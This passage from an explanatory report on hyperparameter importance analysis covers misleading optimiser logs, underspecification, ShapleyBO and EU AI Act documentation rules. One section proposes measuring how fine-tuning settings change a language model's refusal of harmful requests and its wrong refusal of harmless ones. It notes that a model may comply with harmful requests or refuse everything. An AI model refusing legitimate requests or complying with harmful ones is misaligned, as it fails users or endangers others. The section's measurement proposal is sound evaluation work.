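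An average effect, such as the 6-point average gain from lowering the learning rate in the four-run example, is causal even if no developer would ever see it.

An optimiser's log is less reliable because the optimiser picks each configuration based on earlier scores. Suppose a log contains 20 runs that differ in batch size, learning rate and some other settings that have no effect.

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
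|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 10 runs, each scoring 90 | 1 run, scoring 70 |
| Large batch | 1 run, scoring 80 | 8 runs, each scoring 88 |

The small-batch runs average 88.2 and the large-batch runs 87.1, so the small batch looks about 1 point better, but in the original table the large batch is 4 points better. The log is misleading because each batch size almost always appears with the learning rate that suits it. A surrogate that predicts all four combinations correctly and weights them equally gives the right answer. A causal claim based on an optimiser's log is therefore only as reliable as the surrogate's predictions for combinations that the optimiser rarely tried.

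Looking only at good runs causes a similar problem. In the four-run example, the best two runs are the small batch with 90 and the large batch with 88. They differ by 2 points, but changing the batch size alone would lose 10 points in one run and 18 in the other. Local importance shows what distinguishes the best runs from other good ones, so a developer shouldn't read it as the effect of changing a hyperparameter.

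What changes when a hyperparameter is adjusted also depends on the software. In the common version of AdamW, raising the learning rate also strengthens the weight decay applied at each step. The measured effect of the learning rate is still causal, but it includes the effect of the stronger weight decay.

### Correcting a developer's beliefs

Many settings are chosen out of habit and can be wrong. For language models trained on scarce text, for example, the best weight decay was far above the usual value. An importance analysis can show which of these habitual settings are worth questioning.

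The logic solver SPEAR is still the best example of analysis correcting expectations. On bounded model checking problems, Hutter and colleagues found that several standard rules for choosing the next variable, based on how active each variable had been in the search so far, worked well. The more improvised rules did badly. On software verification problems, however, taking variables in the order of their creation was clearly the best rule, though it had initially been suspected of being poor. Someone who had seen only the model checking results would have had good reason to choose a standard rule for software verification too.

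The developer, drawing on his own knowledge of the encoding, explained that creation order has an advantage because the encoding creates the important variables first. Hutter and colleagues cite a personal communication for this explanation, not an experiment. Renumbering the variables at random would test it directly. If the explanation is right, creation order should then lose its advantage.

SPEAR was a favourable case because main effects explained most of the variance and the options were rules a person can describe and compare. Knowing that a learning rate of 0.001 works better than 0.0001 gives a developer much less to reason about.

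A plausible explanation of why a hyperparameter setting works can also be wrong. In the study of damaged bearings, wide kernels kept their advantage even without the high-frequency noise they were thought to filter out.

### Mechanisms

The same accuracies can come from different mechanisms. In the four-run example, the network with a small batch and a high learning rate scores 70 on validation data. Its steps may have been too large and noisy for it to fit even the training data, or it may have fitted the training data perfectly but learned details that don't carry over to new photographs. Both would produce the same four scores, so no calculation on those scores can show which happened.

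The developer could measure accuracy on the training data. If it is also about 70%, the network failed to fit the data. If it is close to 100%, the network failed to generalise. The developer could then repeat the importance analysis with training accuracy as the outcome. If the interaction between batch size and learning rate disappears, the explanation must involve generalisation.

This narrows down the possible mechanisms without confirming any of them. Confirming one requires changing the training process itself, as in the experiment that kept small-batch updates only in the steepest directions and removed a third or more of the damage from a larger batch. The effects behind the variance shares can still refute a theory. For example, a theory that high learning rates always hurt is wrong if the high rate is 8 points better with a large batch.

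### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks with the same score can behave very differently once people use them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The developer then gets an arbitrary one of these models, because the held-out score can't distinguish between them.

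They distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data. In one earlier study, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. A network must use the ink to score as well as possible on such data, so two networks trained the same way should fail in the same way on unmarked skin. If the pipeline is underspecified, they can fail in different ways.

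D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification as follows:

1. Train several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, and check that their held-out scores are about equal.
2. Give each model stress tests. These can compare its accuracy for different groups of people, alter the inputs (for example by adding noise to images), or change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes as it should.
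3. Compare the models. If all of them get worse by the same amount, the usual explanation is a mismatch between the training data and the test. If their results vary widely, the pipeline is underspecified.

The study found evidence of underspecification in every application it tested: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the differences may be larger or smaller in current ones. But a held-out score still can't guarantee behaviour it doesn't measure.

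This is a problem for importance analysis because the arbitrary choices include hyperparameters. One of their examples is the step-size schedule, which developers often choose simply because it makes training work well. The schedule can affect how a model behaves in use even if it leaves the held-out score unchanged, and in that case its importance in an analysis of held-out scores is zero.

Suppose a developer trains many networks with each of two schedules and tests them on ordinary and blurred photographs. The figures are invented.

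| Schedule | Average accuracy, ordinary photographs | Average accuracy, blurred photographs | Standard deviation across seeds, blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 10 |

The schedule doesn't matter for ordinary photographs. For blurred ones, the schedule contributes a variance of 25 and the seed contributes 100, so the schedule explains 20% of the variation and the seed explains the rest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen network trained with schedule B beats one trained with schedule A about 24% of the time.

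Measuring the additional outcome therefore shows the schedule's effect, but the schedule is a poor predictor of how any single network will behave. Finding out how a particular network handles blurred photographs requires testing that network.

### Measuring outcomes other than accuracy

Developers can apply importance methods to any number they can measure for a training run, so they don't have to analyze accuracy alone. Aung and colleagues included training time as an outcome for all three of their networks. They call a hyperparameter non-influential only if its Shapley effect stays below a chosen threshold for every outcome.

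This is better than a rule based on accuracy alone, but the label "non-influential" still applies only to the outcomes they measured, which were overall accuracy and training time for the network that predicts people's income. A setting that made the network less accurate for women and more accurate for men could leave both unchanged and be labelled non-influential. Aung and colleagues argue that opaque tuning is a growing problem in safety-critical uses, where robustness can matter as much as accuracy. An analysis for such uses would need to measure robustness too. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues broadened the outcomes in their analysis by including a measure of unfairness between racial groups.

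Developers could do the same when they fine-tune a language model, which means training a finished model further to adapt it to a task. Suppose they worry that fine-tuning will make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. They could vary the learning rate, the number of epochs and the share of safety examples in the data, with several seeds for each configuration. They would then compute importances for three outcomes:

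- performance on the task
- the share of harmful requests that the model refuses
- the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses

The last outcome is necessary because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect score for harmful requests.

The measurements need more care than measuring accuracy on a large test set. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the test contains 200 such requests, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The measured rates of two equally safe models could easily differ by 3 points, and this noise could appear in the analysis as an interaction. Rare failures are even harder to measure, because if a model fails on one request in 10,000, a test with 200 requests has only a 2% chance of including a failure.

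Variance may also be the wrong summary for safety. Suppose one configuration in a grid of 300 makes the model comply with nearly every harmful request. No setting's main effect would be large, but a developer would want to know about that configuration. Listing the worst configurations for each outcome would reveal it and takes no extra training.

### Individual outputs

To apply importance analysis to the misclassified fox, a developer could train many networks with different settings and use as the outcome the probability that each one assigns to "dog" for that photograph. This would show which settings affect that probability, but not which part of the photograph led a given network to assign it.

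These questions are easy to confuse because methods for both often use Shapley values. SHAP divides a single output of a trained model among the input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age. HyperSHAP divides a model's score, or the variation in it, among the hyperparameters. If a bank gave a rejected applicant a HyperSHAP chart, it would be explaining how it tuned its model, not why the model rejected the application.

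### Evidence from users

Wever and colleagues cite several studies in which users of automated machine learning asked for more interpretable systems. In one, by Xin and colleagues (2021), some users preferred manual development for high-stakes projects because the automated systems lacked interpretability. Users' demand for explanations is not evidence that importance scores would help.

Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, come closer to testing this. Their method, ShapleyBO, explains why a Bayesian optimiser proposes a particular configuration. When the goal is a low loss, the optimiser they study proposes the configuration with the lowest value of

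predicted loss − λ × uncertainty.

The number λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Because Shapley values are linear, each setting's contribution to the proposal splits into a part for predicted loss and a part for uncertainty. A user can then see whether a setting's value was proposed because it is predicted to give a low loss or because it is unexplored.

ShapleyBO recovered the structure built into a test function with two inputs, where the loss depended more on one input and the noise depended 100 times as strongly on the other. The test added a penalty for noise to the formula. The input with more influence on the loss contributed an average of 158 to lowering the predicted loss, compared with 48 for the other. The input with more influence on the noise contributed 87 to avoiding noise, and the other contributed almost nothing.

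Their main experiment concerned a soft exosuit that supports the wearer's back. It has two settings, the amount of help with lifting and the amount of help with lowering. In an earlier study, 15 healthy people had lifted a 2 kg load with different settings and said which of two they preferred. Rodemann and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much each person would like any combination of settings. They then compared five ways of searching for the best one:

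- the optimiser alone
- a simulated person alone
- a team in which the simulated person replaces every second proposal
- a team in which the simulated person replaces a proposal if the ratio of the two settings differs from their own usual ratio by more than a factor of two
- a team that applies the same rule to the ratio of the settings' Shapley values for the predicted result

The experiment included 40 simulations per person, each with 10 trials after 3 starting points. The team with Shapley values did best for all 15 people, and its lead was statistically significant for 10 of them.

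This result is weak evidence about human understanding, because no human saw a Shapley value. The simulated person was a second Bayesian optimiser that started with 90 data points and could calculate its own Shapley values to compare with those of the proposal. A developer doesn't have such numbers in mind. The advantage also depended on the simulated person's knowledge. When Rodemann and colleagues drastically reduced the 90 data points, all three teams did worse than the optimiser alone.

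The experiment shows that Shapley values can indicate when a well-informed partner should overrule an optimiser, at least with two settings. Rodemann and colleagues call for a study with real users. For neural networks, such a study could give every developer the same number of training runs but only half of them an importance chart. It should compare both the developers' best scores and how well they predict the scores of untried configurations, because a developer can get a good score by tuning whatever is at the top of the chart without understanding why it matters.

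### Explanations as cover

Wever and colleagues warn of "explainability-based white-washing", in which organisations use explanations to justify questionable actions or outcomes. This could happen with hyperparameters, though they don't give an example. Suppose a company chose a small batch size for convenience, and this lowers accuracy by 18 points at the learning rate it uses. If the company includes a learning rate that breaks training in its analysis, as in the six-run example, it can publish a chart in which batch size accounts for 0.1% of the variance. The figure would be correct, but most readers would conclude that the choice of batch size made no difference.

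If a company publishes the hyperparameter ranges and interactions behind its importance analysis, an expert could spot a misleading result. Publishing the runs themselves is better because outsiders can recompute the importances with other ranges. Neither helps if the company never measured the outcome that matters, such as the error rate for a minority group.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to document their design choices, and part of the wording seems to call for importance analysis. *Annex IV* requires the documentation of a high-risk AI system to include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the goal of the optimisation, and "the relevance of the different parameters". *Annex XI* (2024) has almost the same wording for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and applies it to the training process too.

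Neither passage defines "parameters". Elsewhere, *Annex XI* requires the developer to state the model's "number of parameters", which normally means its learned weights. That meaning makes little sense here, because nobody can describe the relevance of billions of individual weights. The phrase comes right after design choices and the goal of optimisation, so hyperparameters are a plausible but not certain reading.

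The most detailed guidance is a form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily. The form repeats the phrase about parameters, and developers describe the training process in a recommended maximum of about 400 words. The sample answer mentions random starting weights, the Adam training algorithm, one pass over the main training data and 10 epochs of training on human preferences. These are hyperparameters or close to it, which supports the broader reading. But the sample includes no ranges, alternatives or measured effects, so a developer could apparently fill in the form without an importance analysis. In a separate field, developers explain how and why they made the key design choices, in a recommended 200 words. An importance analysis would be useful evidence there, but developers aren't asked for one.

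The parts of Annex IV on testing may do more for transparency. They require test logs, measures of accuracy and robustness, information on potentially discriminatory effects, and an explanation of why the performance measures are appropriate. These requirements concern the finished system, which needs testing because of underspecification.

Not all of these duties apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

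| Type of AI | Relevant annex | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Annex XI | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the uses listed in the Act | Annex IV | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate | Annex IV | August 2028 |

The dates for high-risk systems are later than in the original law because delays to technical standards and national oversight had made compliance harder than expected, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Developers of free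 and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Even complete documentation may reach few people. The European Commission's form marks the answers about training and design choices for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not for companies that build products on the model. These bodies receive the answers only on request and must keep them confidential. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.
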